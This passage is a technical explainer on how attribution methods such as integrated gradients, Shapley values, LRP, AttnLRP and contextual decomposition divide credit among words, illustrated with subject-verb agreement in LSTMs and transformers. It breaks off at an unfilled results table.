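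Exact ties are unlikely in real embeddings, but near-ties can produce lopsided scores. If a is 1 and b is 0.9, then a is the larger input at every point on the path after the start. Integrated gradients therefore give a the full 4 and b nothing, even though b alone would produce an output of 3.6. The Shapley values are 2.2 for a and 1.8 for b. A word that gets zero from integrated gradients may still be a good substitute for the word that gets all the credit.

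### What the axioms leave open

The two methods can also disagree about cues that need each other. For example, f(a, b) = 4 · a · b² is 4 with both cues and 0 with only one. Along the path from zero, where both cues equal α, the gradient for a is 4α², which integrates to 4/3, and the gradient for b is 8α², which integrates to 8/3. Integrated gradients therefore gives b twice as much credit as a. The Shapley values are 2 and 2 because they depend only on the values of f when each cue is fully present or absent.

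Both results add up to 4, and both methods satisfy suitable versions of all four axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that infinitely many methods do so once inputs can vary continuously, and they show which further requirements lead to each method. Both derivations require scores that don't depend on an input's units or zero point. Integrated gradients then follow from proportionality, which requires scores to be proportional to the inputs if the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline follows instead from demand monotonicity, which requires that if raising an input never lowers the output, raising it must not lower its score.

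In Sundararajan and Najmi's example, the output is (x₁ + x₂)³, with x₁ = 5, x₂ = 1 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients credit x₁ with 180 of the total 216 and x₂ with 36, the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs. Shapley values credit them with 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi find the proportional split "a bit more principled", but nothing about the function makes that split correct.

Claims that an attribution method is unique need care. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues presented integrated gradients as the only method of its type to treat symmetric inputs alike, though they acknowledged that averaging over several paths satisfies the same axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claim, and they prove uniqueness from several other sets of axioms. For min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3, integrated gradients give the smaller input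 all the credit, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

For words, the choice of method depends on whether partly present cues matter. A reader either sees "dogs" or does not, and an embedding at 40% of its strength is not a word. This favours Shapley values, which use only complete words and their replacements. However, they require many more runs of the model, and mixing real and replaced words can produce inputs just as unnatural as a weakened embedding.

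### What stands in for a missing word

So far we have assumed that an absent cue is zero. Changing that assumption can change the scores as much as changing the method. Sarpong and Commey show this with the product of two inputs, and the joint model 4 · a · b behaves the same way. Integrated gradients assign 2 to each cue when the baseline contains neither. When the baseline already contains a, they assign 0 to a and all 4 to b, because only b differs between the baseline and the real input. Both results are correct because each measures the change from a different baseline.

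A method can replace a word with a fixed stand-in, such as a zero embedding, or draw replacement words at random and average the outputs. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) distinguishes drawing words that fit the remaining context from drawing them without regard to it, and also tests these options on formal languages.

For example, suppose texts contain only "these dogs" and "this dog", equally often. A model ignores the determiner ("this" or "these") and outputs 4 for a plural noun and −4 for a singular one. How much credit does "these" get in "these dogs"?

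| | Replacement fits the remaining word | Replacement drawn independently |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither word kept | 0 | 0 |
| Output with only "these" kept | 4 | 0 |
| Output with only "dogs" kept | 4 | 4 |
| Output with both words kept | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley value of "these" | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley value of "dogs" | 2 | 4 |

If the replacement noun must agree with the determiner, "these" can only go with "dogs", and the model outputs 4. The result is the same as for the redundant model, even though this model never uses the determiner, because the redundancy is in the texts. If the noun is instead sampled independently, "these" is paired with "dogs" half the time and with "dog" the other half, so the outputs of 4 and −4 average to zero. The determiner correctly gets zero credit, but the calculation runs the model on "these dog", which never occurs in the texts.

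Leave-one-out has even more trouble when it replaces the removed word with one that fits the context. The only noun that fits after "these" is "dogs", so the method replaces "dogs" with itself. Both words then score zero, even though the output depends entirely on one of them.

Sampling replacement values that fit the remaining cues is called the conditional or observational approach, and its results are also known as on-manifold Shapley values. Sampling them independently of those cues is called the marginal, interventional or off-manifold approach. These names are not used consistently. For example, *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists random and interventional replacement as separate options, and uses "interventional" only for sampling that follows the causal structure of the data.

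### The case for independent replacements

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for independent sampling on causal grounds. In their example, as in "these dogs", two inputs always have equal values and the function uses only one of them. Conditional sampling gives the unused input a nonzero score, and independent sampling gives it zero.

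They start from the fact that a model's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the things those inputs represent are related in the world. Number agreement links "these" to "dogs" in English, but an experimenter can feed the model any two words. To find the effect of one input, the experimenter sets its value without affecting the other inputs. The other inputs should therefore follow their usual distribution, not the distribution they have when that value occurs naturally. Sampling "dogs" because "these" is present mixes the effect of the determiner with the effect of the noun.

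SHAP was originally justified using conditional sampling, and its software sampled independently as an approximation. Contrary to a common view of SHAP, Janzing and colleagues argue that independent sampling gives the right quantity and that attempts to get closer to the conditional one make the method worse.

Conditional sampling also undermines the axioms that make Shapley values attractive. The axioms hold for v, the function that assigns an output to each set of words, but v now depends on the texts as well as the model. Giving credit to "these" does not violate the dummy axiom for v, because "these" changes v, but most users expect the axiom to mean that a word the model ignores gets no credit. Sundararajan and Najmi show that linearity can fail in the same way. They also trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes. The model used only 3 of its 10 input variables, but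 conditional sampling gave nonzero scores to the other 7.

They found another problem when the replacements come directly from a data set. If each value in an input occurs nowhere else in the data, fixing any one of them leaves only the original input to sample from. The first variable in every order then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every variable the same score, regardless of the model. Language data quickly come close to this, since few sentences in any corpus share even a handful of words in the same positions. Jumelet and Zuidema mention earlier work that used BERT to generate the replacements. That avoids the shortage of data, but the scores then depend on BERT as well as on the model being explained.

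### The case for replacements that fit

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that independent sampling runs a model on inputs it wasn't trained to handle. In their example, splicing together pixels from different images of handwritten digits produces noise. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example closer to "these dog", in which census records combine "never married" with "husband".

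To measure this distortion, Frye and colleagues built data with a known answer. Each record had 20 numbers, all noisy readings of the same hidden value, except that in 1% of records the first five readings pointed to the opposite value. A model learned to identify these outliers perfectly. A correct explanation should give the five deviant readings the highest scores. With independent sampling, a quarter of explanations failed to do this at the lowest noise level and two thirds failed at the highest. Explanations with conditional sampling failed far less often. Independent sampling spliced records together in a way that broke the agreement between readings. This created new outliers, and the scores reflected the model's response to them.

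The phrase "these dogs" can show the same effect on a small scale. If we change the model to output 0 instead of 4 for the ungrammatical "this dogs" and leave its other outputs alone, it behaves as before on every phrase in the texts. But with independent sampling, the average output when only "dogs" is kept falls from 4 to 2, and the Shapley value of "these" rises from 0 to 1. The new value correctly reflects that the changed model uses the determiner, but it comes entirely from a phrase that never appears in the texts.

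Two models that agree on all realistic inputs get the same conditional scores, which Frye and colleagues consider a strength. They trained a network to predict income from census data, then adjusted it to suppress its dependence on sex. The two versions made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data. Independent sampling gave sex a score of zero in the adjusted version, which would reassure an auditor even though the predictions had hardly changed. Conditional sampling gave similar scores for both versions.

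The same property is a weakness for finding out which words a model uses. Suppose one model uses only the noun, a second uses only the determiner, and a third gets half its output from each. All three output 4 for "these dogs" and −4 for "this dog". For "these dogs", conditional Shapley values give each word 2 in all three models. Independent sampling gives "these" 0 and "dogs" 4 in the first model, 4 and 0 in the second, and 2 each in the third.

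Frye and colleagues also show that, with conditional scores, v(S) approaches the probability of the outcome given only the features in S as a model's predictions approach the true probabilities. For a language model, the score of "these" would then measure how much information the word gives about the coming verb in English, whether or not the model uses that information.

### Which option fits the question?

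Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither independent nor conditional scores are right in general, and they give a case for each. The case for independent scores is a bank's model that predicts loan defaults for applicants who want to know what to change. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by score, then changed up to ten of them, one after another, to their average values. Following the independent scores lowered the predicted risk much more than following the conditional scores, which gave some of the credit to features the model hardly used.

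The second case concerns biology rather than a model. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than independent scores did, because they spread credit to genes that the regression had left out. Another solution was to fit a regression that spreads weight over correlated genes, and then use independent scores.

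An analyst who asks whether a language model uses "these" or "dogs" is in the same position as the loan applicant. Independent replacement suits that question better, although it may create strange inputs. Conditional scores suit a linguist who wants to know which English words predict a verb's number.

The dispute was still open in 2026. Sarpong and Commey treat the two options as answers to different questions, conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and propose a checklist for stating them. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and leaves the marginal one aside. The conditional version is hard to compute mainly because the distribution of the missing features is usually unknown and has to be estimated for each set of remaining features. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley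 Feature Importance* (2026) gives this difficulty as the reason conditional scores had lacked confidence intervals with a proven guarantee, and develops such intervals for population-wide scores.

### Impossibility results

Some problems remain whichever replacement one chooses. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of strongly correlated features can simultaneously reflect the model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every pair of features in order. If two features carry the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run may produce one that relies more on the second. A ranking must then change between the two models, misrepresent one of them, or declare a tie.

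In their survey of 77 public data sets, 68% showed feature rankings that changed when the model was retrained. Averaging the scores of at least 25 models brought such changes below 1%, but produced ties between equivalent features. The theorem means that if one trained language model relies on "many" and not "people", a second model trained on the same text may do the reverse. It does not make the scores for either model wrong.

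Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask a different question in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, namely whether a score for one model reveals how its output responds to a change in the input. They study methods, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, that are both complete and linear, where linear means that a feature with no interactions gets the score it would have on its own. Some later papers misreport the result, including one by Caraker and colleagues, who cite it as proof that no method can be both complete and linear.

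For any two ways a model's output might respond to small changes in a feature, such as rising or falling, a rich enough class of models contains one model of each kind with the same score for that feature. This is possible because the score also depends on the model's behaviour near the baseline, which can vary freely without affecting its behaviour near the real input. Someone who sees only the score therefore has no guarantee of identifying the model's response more reliably than by guessing at random.

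This is a worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten on each of eight standard data sets of tables and images. They used the scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both tasks. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables, but every method was near chance on images.

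The theorem covers inputs that vary continuously, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few values. It does not directly cover a cue that is either present or absent, but the redundant and joint models show the same problem for such cues. Each cue scores 2 in both models, yet removing one cue leaves the output unchanged in the redundant model and lowers it by 4 in the joint model.

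Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on the relevant inputs. For two cues, this takes four runs: with both, with each alone, and with neither. Comparing the four outputs shows whether the cues duplicate each other, need each other, or have additive effects. This requires no rule for dividing credit, although the analyst still has to choose what replaces a missing word. The number of runs doubles with each additional cue, so the approach works best for a few words chosen in advance.

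## How do methods that trace the prediction through the network split joint effects?

As the number of cues grows, running a model on every combination soon becomes impractical. Decomposition methods instead examine only the computation the model performed on the actual sentence, split its result into parts, and assign the parts to words. Sums are easy to split. If a neuron adds 3 from "dogs" and −1 from "cat", each word is credited with the number it contributed. Products and curved functions are harder to split because each word's effect can depend on the others. Each method therefore needs a rule for dividing the credit for joint effects at these steps.

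In a transformer, the most important product is in attention, where a head multiplies each position's value (the content it passes on) by an attention weight. The head sets the weights by comparing a query from the position it is updating with a key from every position it can draw on. A better match gives a larger weight, and a softmax makes the weights add up to 1. A word can therefore influence the result by supplying content or by affecting the weights. If one number in a value is 5 and the weight is 0.8, the position adds 4 to the output. The methods differ in how much of this 4 they credit to the weight.

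### LRP: the content takes all

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the logit as an amount of relevance and passes it backwards through the network, from each neuron to the neurons that fed into it. A word's score is the relevance that reaches its embedding. LRP can also start from the difference between two logits. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) does this to compare singular and plural verbs.

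In a linear layer, neuron j computes z_j, the sum of its inputs zᵢ times their weights wᵢⱼ, plus a constant called a bias. The inputs receive

Rᵢ = Σ [ zᵢ wᵢⱼ / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) ] × R_j, with the sum running over all neurons j that input i feeds

Each input gets a share of the neuron's relevance equal to its share of the summed contributions. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. If "dogs" contributes 3 and "cat" contributes −1, and the neuron's relevance is 2, the words get 3 and −1. When contributions nearly cancel, conflicting cues can get very large scores of opposite sign. For example, contributions of 3 and −2.9 give scores of 30 and −29 times the neuron's relevance.

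LRP passes relevance unchanged through an activation function, the curved step in a feedforward block that turns one number into another. This helps with the redundant cues a and b from the model 4 · min(a + b, 1), for which gradient times input gives zero. If a network computes this function with one unit that adds the cues and caps the sum at 1, the full relevance of 4 passes through the cap, and the linear rule gives 2 to each cue.

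In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) worked out how to handle the steps specific to transformers. They required conservation, meaning that the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and found that gradient times input violates it at layer normalisation and attention. Layer normalisation divides the numbers at a position by their standard deviation, so doubling all the inputs hardly changes the result, and gradient times input loses nearly all the relevance. Conservation fails at attention because the attention weights depend on the same words as the values.

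Ali and colleagues treat the standard deviations and the attention weights as constants on the backward pass. Attention then becomes a linear layer, so the linear rule applies. In code, this means blocking the gradient at these two steps and computing ordinary gradient times input. In the example, the value gets all 4 and the weight gets nothing. They note that the query side implicitly receives zero relevance.

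LRP can miss the influence of words that affect where a head attends, such as "that" in "The dogs that the cat ___", where the next verb agrees with "cat". Suppose "that" changes the query at the last position so that a head reads number from "cat" instead of "dogs". LRP credits "cat" with the number it supplied, but gives "that" no credit by this route, even though the head would have read number from "dogs" without it. "That" may still get credit by another route, for instance if an earlier layer copied information from it into the value at "cat". A low LRP score for a function word is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored it.

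### AttnLRP: half each

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that treating attention weights as constant gives queries and keys no relevance. Their method divides the relevance of a product equally among its factors, so the value and the weight get 2 each. They derive this split from the Shapley value with a baseline of zero, which divides a joint effect equally.

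However, zero is a debatable baseline for an attention weight, because a head that attends equally to four positions gives each a weight of 0.25. If the baseline is 0.25 for the weight and zero for the value, the Shapley values are about 1.4 for the weight and 2.6 for the value.

The weight's share still has to pass through the softmax to reach any words. Write xᵢ for the attention score of position i before the softmax and sᵢ for the weight after it. The rule is

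R(xᵢ) = xᵢ × [ R(sᵢ) − sᵢ × Σ R(s_j) ], with the sum running over all positions j

Arras and colleagues point out that this is gradient times input, applied to the softmax alone. Suppose two positions have attention scores of 1.39 and 0, which give weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The first position's value is 5 and the second's is 0, so the first weight has a relevance of 2 and the second has none. The first attention score then receives 1.39 × (2 − 0.8 × 2), or about 0.55, and the second receives 0. The first score is a product of query and key, so each gets about 0.28.

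Achtibat and colleagues assign the other 1.45 to a hidden bias rather than to any word, reasoning that a softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero. They also tried two older rules that pass all the relevance through the softmax. On a question about Mount Everest, those rules produced scores between −10¹⁵ and 10¹⁵, while the scores from LRP and AttnLRP stayed between −4 and 4.

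Under the softmax rule, adding 1 to both attention scores changes how credit is divided between them, even though the attention weights and the head's output stay exactly the same. The two scores now receive 0.95 and −0.40 instead of 0.55 and 0, so the total is still 0.55.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with products of three factors. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, a network can multiply the first two numbers first or the last two first. Splitting credit equally at each step gives the numbers 6, 6 and 12 in the first case and 12, 6 and 6 in the second. If the network multiplied all three in one step, each would get 8. Leave-one-out gives each number 24, whatever the order. The paper confirms the effect with two image classifiers that use a simplified attention without softmax. The classifiers computed the same function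 in different orders, and their AttnLRP scores correlated at only 0.79.

Equal splitting favours the factor that is multiplied in last. In attention this is the value, because the model combines the query and key before it multiplies by the value. The word that supplies the value starts with half the relevance, and the words that supply the query and key share whatever part of the other half passes back through the softmax.

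Tests of the two conventions on real models give conflicting results. Achtibat and colleagues removed words from the input in order of their scores and measured how quickly the prediction got worse. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia with LLaMA 2-7B, AttnLRP scored 10.9 and LRP 7.9, where higher is better. On the much smaller BERT, You and colleagues compared both methods with leave-one-out scores. For short film reviews, LRP correlated with leave-one-out at 0.52 and AttnLRP at 0.22. For longer reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. Neither result settles how to divide a product. Leave-one-out credits each factor with the whole effect, so agreement with it can't show that a split is right.

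Work from 2025 has made these methods easier to use and extended them to other parts of the model. Arras and colleagues showed how to compute AttnLRP as a modified gradient times input, which ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of operations that standard software records for computing gradients, so it does not depend on a particular architecture, though each type of operation still needs a rule. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) addresses positional encoding, the information about where each word stands. Earlier versions of LRP overlooked it, according to the paper, which broke conservation and lost the relevance that belongs to position and structure. This could matter for agreement, since "dogs" may be the subject partly because of where it stands.

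### ALTI-Logit: credit by layer and by mixture

Ferrando and colleagues (2023) use the fact that the representation at the last position is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all attention and feedforward blocks. The model computes a word's logit by multiplying this representation by a fixed list of numbers for that word. The logit is therefore the sum of separate contributions from the embedding and each block.

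ALTI-Logit first splits each attention block's output into contributions from each position. Like LRP, it holds the attention weights and standard deviations constant, so each position's content gets full credit for its product with the attention weight. In the example, the value again gets all 4.

A position in a middle layer contains information from several words, because earlier attention has mixed them. ALTI-Logit estimates what fraction of each position came from each position one layer below, with the fractions adding up to 1. Multiplying these tables of fractions across layers gives each input word's share of every position. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first position and a quarter of the second, so it gets 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. Its final score is the sum of these amounts over all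 layers.

The shares measure how much of a position came from a word, regardless of how the word affected the logit. If "dogs" and "cat" each make up half of a position that adds 2 to the logit of "bark" over "barks", each gets 1, even if "dogs" supplied 3 and "cat" −1. ALTI-Logit therefore cannot show when two cues within a single position push the logit in opposite directions.

The other limitation is that ALTI-Logit credits the output of a feedforward block at the last position to the block itself and doesn't trace it back to words. Arras and colleagues explain that the method assumes feedforward blocks do not mix information between positions. Each block does process one position at a time, but attention may already have brought information from several words into that position. If a feedforward unit there is active only when the position contains both a plural subject and a sign that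 no relative clause has begun, it computes a joint effect of several words, and none of them gets credit for it. The method does count feedforward outputs at earlier positions as part of those positions' content if attention reads them later.

This avoids an arbitrary split, but if attention adds 1 to the logit and the feedforward blocks add 3, the word scores account for only a quarter of the total. Arras and colleagues extended the method to Llama models and found that it identified the subject better than AttnLRP in some model families and worse in others.

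### Contextual Decomposition: inside and outside

Contextual Decomposition makes the choice about joint effects explicit. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, designed it for LSTMs, which read one word at a time and update a memory as follows:

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new content

Like attention weights, the gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much gets through. The analyst chooses a word or phrase, and the method splits the memory and output at each step into an inside part, which comes from the phrase, and an outside part. The logit is the sum of an inside score, an outside score and a constant.

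Before it can split the products, the method has to split the gates and the new content. Each is a curved function of a sum of terms from the phrase, the other words and an intercept, which is a learned constant. Murdoch and colleagues average each term's effect over the orders in which the terms could be added. For two terms in the function tanh, the first gets

L(y₁) = ½ [ tanh(y₁) − tanh(0) + tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂) ]

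This is a small Shapley calculation inside each neuron. It uses at most four terms, so it is cheap.

The products can now be multiplied out. The forget gate has three parts (inside, outside and intercept) and the old memory has two, which makes six terms. The input gate and the new content have three parts each, which makes nine more. Jumelet and colleagues generalised the method by letting the analyst choose which of these 15 cross-terms count as inside. Their main setting differs from the original in two rows:

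| What the term multiplies | Terms | Original | Generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside with inside, or inside with intercept | 5 | inside | inside |
| Inside content with outside gate | 2 | outside | inside |
| Outside content with inside gate | 2 | outside | outside |
| Outside with outside, or outside with intercept | 5 | outside | outside |
| Intercept with intercept | 1 | outside | inside while the network reads the phrase |

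Suppose the memory holds 5 from "dogs" when the network reads "near", and the forget gate is 0.8, so 4 remains. Of the gate's 0.8, "near" contributes 0.4, "dogs" 0.1 and the intercept 0.3. If "dogs" is the phrase, the original method counts 5 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 2 as inside and the other 2 as outside. The generalised method counts all 4 as inside.

If the analyst chooses "near" as the phrase, both versions assign the 2 that depends on both words to the outside part. In the original method, neither word's score includes this 2. For each phrase, the inside and outside parts add up to the logit, but the inside scores of the separate words do not.

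Jumelet and colleagues justify their change by arguing that the subject fixes the form of the verb, while the words in between determine its timing. If the network keeps "plural" because "near" shows that the verb is still to come, the original method removes part of that information from the subject's score, whereas the generalised method leaves it there. "Near" still gets no credit for its part in the timing. LRP follows the same convention for attention, where it gives all the credit to content, and Jumelet and colleagues took the idea from an earlier version of LRP for LSTMs.

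The stricter original rule suits a different purpose, which is measuring what a word contributes by itself. Murdoch and colleagues examined the word "favorite" in a review containing "used to be my favorite". Contextual Decomposition gave it a positive score because the rule excludes its interaction with "used to be". Leave-one-out, integrated gradients and two other methods did not identify it as positive.

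Although the Shapley step is small, the choice of orders in it can change the results. Murdoch and colleagues put the intercept first in every order because this worked better for them. Jumelet and colleagues used all orders, since a fixed first place gives the intercept more credit. In one test, they compared both choices on the same network and sentences. They kept only the subject's inside part, without any intercept interactions, and checked whether it favoured the right verb. For singular subjects in the simplest sentences, it did so in 8% of cases with the intercept first and in 70% with all orders.

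*Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues, 2021) extends the generalised method to an LSTM with an attention layer. At the softmax, it takes the softmax of the inside scores alone as the inside part and the remainder as the outside part, rather than averaging over orders. Any joint effect on the attention weights therefore goes to the outside. The phrase also gets some credit even when it adds nothing to any attention score, because the inside scores are then all zero and their softmax still gives every position equal weight.

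### Token-wise decomposition: exact, with shared settings

*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) decomposes the transformer's representations into a separate vector for each input word and one for biases. At every position and layer, these vectors add up to the model's actual representation. The vectors at the final layer give each word's contribution to every logit.

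These methods need a layer's steps to be linear so that they can apply the layer to each list separately. They therefore take the attention weights and standard deviations from the undecomposed input and use them for every word. For the activation function, they use the tangent line at the function's actual input. They multiply each word's part by the slope and add the tangent's constant to the bias list.

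Suppose the activation squares its input, and the input is 3, with 2 coming from "dogs" and 1 from "cat". The output is 9. The tangent to y² at y = 3 is 6y − 9, so "dogs" gets 12, "cat" gets 6 and the bias gets −9. These add up to 9 because the tangent meets the curve at y = 3. LRP, which passes relevance through the activation unchanged, would give "dogs" 6 and "cat" 3.

Oh and Schuler call their decomposition exact in this sense. It reproduces the model's output without error and works for practically every current transformer. But the slope of 6 depends on both words. With "dogs" alone, the input would be 2, the slope 4 and the output 4, whereas the decomposition assigns 12 to "dogs". Attention weights raise the same problem, because a word that only changes the attention weights gets no credit for doing so, as in LRP. The contributions equal gradient times input computed with the attention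 weights and standard deviations held constant.

Oh and Schuler measure a word's importance by subtracting its contributions from all the logits and computing how much the log-probability of the next word falls. This takes a single run of the model. The subtraction doesn't remove all of the word's influence, because the attention weights and slopes are still those of the full sentence. They used the measure to ask whether models rely more on collocation or on syntax.

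### What adding up to the logit guarantees

A decomposition can add up to the whole logit without assigning all of it to words. Arras and colleagues note that LRP's word scores sum to the logit only if every bias in the model is zero, a condition useful mainly for checking the software. In a trained model, the biases absorb part of the relevance, and that part can be large.

The redundant model shows how large. Besides the capped unit, a network can compute 4 · min(a + b, 1) as 4 − 4 · max(1 − a − b, 0). This version starts from a constant of 4 and subtracts something only if the cues fall short of 1. With both cues fully present, the results are:

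| Method and network | Credit to a | Credit to b | Credit to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, capped unit | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Token-wise decomposition, capped unit | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Either method, constant minus shortfall | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Every row adds up to 4, and the two networks give the same output for every input. Shapley values and integrated gradients would also be the same for both networks, because they depend only on the function. Decomposition methods also depend on how the network computes that function, which is useful for studying the mechanism, but a zero score may reflect where the constants are in the network.

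A word's LRP score also does not predict how the output changes when the word is removed. Suppose an attention head gives "cat" a weight of 0.8 and a value of 5, and "dogs" a weight of 0.2 and a value of −5. The output is 4 − 1 = 3, and LRP assigns 4 to "cat" and −1 to "dogs". If the head can no longer attend to "cat", the softmax gives "dogs" the full weight of 1, and the output becomes −5. Removing "cat" therefore lowers the output by 8, twice its LRP score.

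In *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, Saphra and Lopez (2020) report that the inside and outside parts produced by Contextual Decomposition added up to their LSTM's logits with an average error of less than one part in 100,000. They warn that this figure does not measure errors in dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions with other words. For example, changing the words outside the phrase might change the inside part, even though the effect should fall mostly on the outside part.

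## What do the scores show when cues conflict?

In "The boys near the car greet", the subject "boys" requires a plural verb, while the attractor "car" favours a singular one. If a model follows the grammar, "boys" should get a large positive score and "car" a smaller negative one. Some sentences show this pattern, but in others the subject gets little credit for a correct verb, or even appears to favour the wrong one. Most of the evidence from word scores dates from 2019 to 2021 and concerns small LSTMs, but studies from 2025 and 2026 have looked for the same effects inside transformers.

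### A default that belongs to no word

Jumelet and colleagues studied a two-layer LSTM trained on Wikipedia text. Their test sentences combined singular and plural subjects with singular and plural attractors, as in "The boys near the car greet". They used Generalised Contextual Decomposition, which splits a verb's logit into the part due to a chosen phrase and the rest. For plural verbs, the subject contributed the largest part. For singular verbs, the subject contributed surprisingly little, and words without grammatical number, such as prepositions, contributed strongly.

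To find out where the rest came from, Jumelet and colleagues separated the contributions of the words from those of the model's intercepts, in the gates and in the last layer, where each vocabulary word has its own. They then used only one part of the logit to choose between the two verb forms. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Subject and attractor | Full model | Subject's part | Gate intercepts' part | Subject's part without gate intercepts |
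|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| Singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

The gate intercepts favor the singular verb almost every time, whatever the subject, so they are right for singular subjects without using them and wrong for plural ones. Jumelet and colleagues call this default reasoning, meaning that the model predicts a singular verb unless a plural noun shifts the prediction. Much of the credit for a singular verb therefore goes to the intercepts rather than to any word in the sentence. The words still affect the intercepts' contribution to some extent, because they control the gates through which these constants pass.

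The asymmetry is real but smaller than the table suggests. In the training text, the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as frequent as the singular forms, and the last layer's intercepts favour them. Every column of the table includes those intercepts. Without them, the subject's part favours the right verb for over 99% of singular subjects. Removing the gate intercepts as well lowers this to 89% with a singular attractor and 84% with a plural one. A singular noun therefore does carry a singular signal in this model, although the gate intercepts add to it and the last layer's intercepts work against it.

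As with the simplest sentences, the size of the effect depends on where the method places the intercepts when it splits a gate. If the intercepts always come first, the 60.5% in the table drops to 14%, but the direction of the asymmetry stays the same.

Pronouns showed a similar default. In sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because he/she", the last layer has an intercept of 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she". That difference alone makes "he" about five times as probable as "she". When the subject was female and the object male, the subject's contribution favoured "he" in 29% of sentences with these intercepts included and in under 1% without them. "He" was nearly four times as frequent as "she" in training, so the default for gender is the more common form, unlike the default for number, which is the rarer one. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that frequency does not directly determine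 the default.

### The subject's lead over the other noun

Hao applied LRP to the difference between the logits of the two verb forms in the same LSTM. A constant that favours the singular form remains in that difference, and LRP assigns it to the model's biases.

Hao recorded how often each noun had the largest score in the sentence, ignoring the sign. These are the results for sentences with two nouns, in percent:

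| Example | Correct verb | Subject scores highest | Other noun scores highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mechanic said the manager laughs | 96 | 55 | 11 |
| The manager that the skater admires | 90 | 54 | 23 |
| The customer that hates the dancer laughs | 87 | 46 | 21 |
| The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs | 84 | 32 | 28 |
| The officers that the parents hate laugh | 69 | 16 | 22 |
| The officers the parents hate laugh | 57 | 20 | 29 |

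Accuracy has a correlation of 0.65 with how often the subject scores highest and −0.65 with how often the other noun does. This is suggestive but weak evidence that the LSTM matches verbs with their subjects. The first correlation covers ten sentence types, and the two with object relative clauses, in the last rows of the table, account for much of it. Without them, Hao's published figures give a correlation of only about 0.37. Another problem is that the sign of the scores is ignored, so a subject that pushed strongly towards the wrong verb would count as a success.

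In most sentence types, the subject's score was clearly larger than the other noun's when the LSTM chose the right verb, but the two were closer in size when it chose the wrong one. If the nouns differ in number, scores of similar size and opposite sign nearly cancel, so smaller influences can decide the verb. For object relatives, the other noun outscored the subject even in correct predictions, and Hao concludes that the LSTM cannot handle this construction.

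A capital letter was one of the smaller influences. With phrases like "The surgeon in front of the ministers", accuracy was 84% when the sentence began with "The" and 65% when it began with "the". Hao suggests that the capital can help settle a conflict between two nouns because "The" nearly always opens a sentence, so the noun after it is likely to be the subject.

It can even reverse the sign of a noun's score. Hao fitted a line to the scores of nouns and their determiners:

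score of "the" plus noun = 0.287 × score of noun + 0.642

A noun with a score of −1 thus belongs to a phrase with a score of about +0.36. The phrase and the noun had opposite signs like this in 22% of cases. In sentences such as "The senator knows many different foreign languages and is", singular subjects had slightly negative scores on average, but the score for "the" offset them. Judged by the noun's score alone, "senator" would seem to favour "are".

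### When a plural subject seems to favour the singular verb

Instead of comparing the subject with other words, Kersten and colleagues compared the subject's scores for the two verb forms. In their subject attribution task, a method passes on a sentence if the subject's score is higher for the verb that agrees with it. They trained an LSTM and an LSTM with a single attention head, called SHA-RNN, in both English and Dutch, and scored them with Generalised Contextual Decomposition. The English results for sentences such as "The boys at the car greet" were, in percent:

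| Subject and attractor | LSTM: correct verb | LSTM: task passed | SHA-RNN: correct verb | SHA-RNN: task passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
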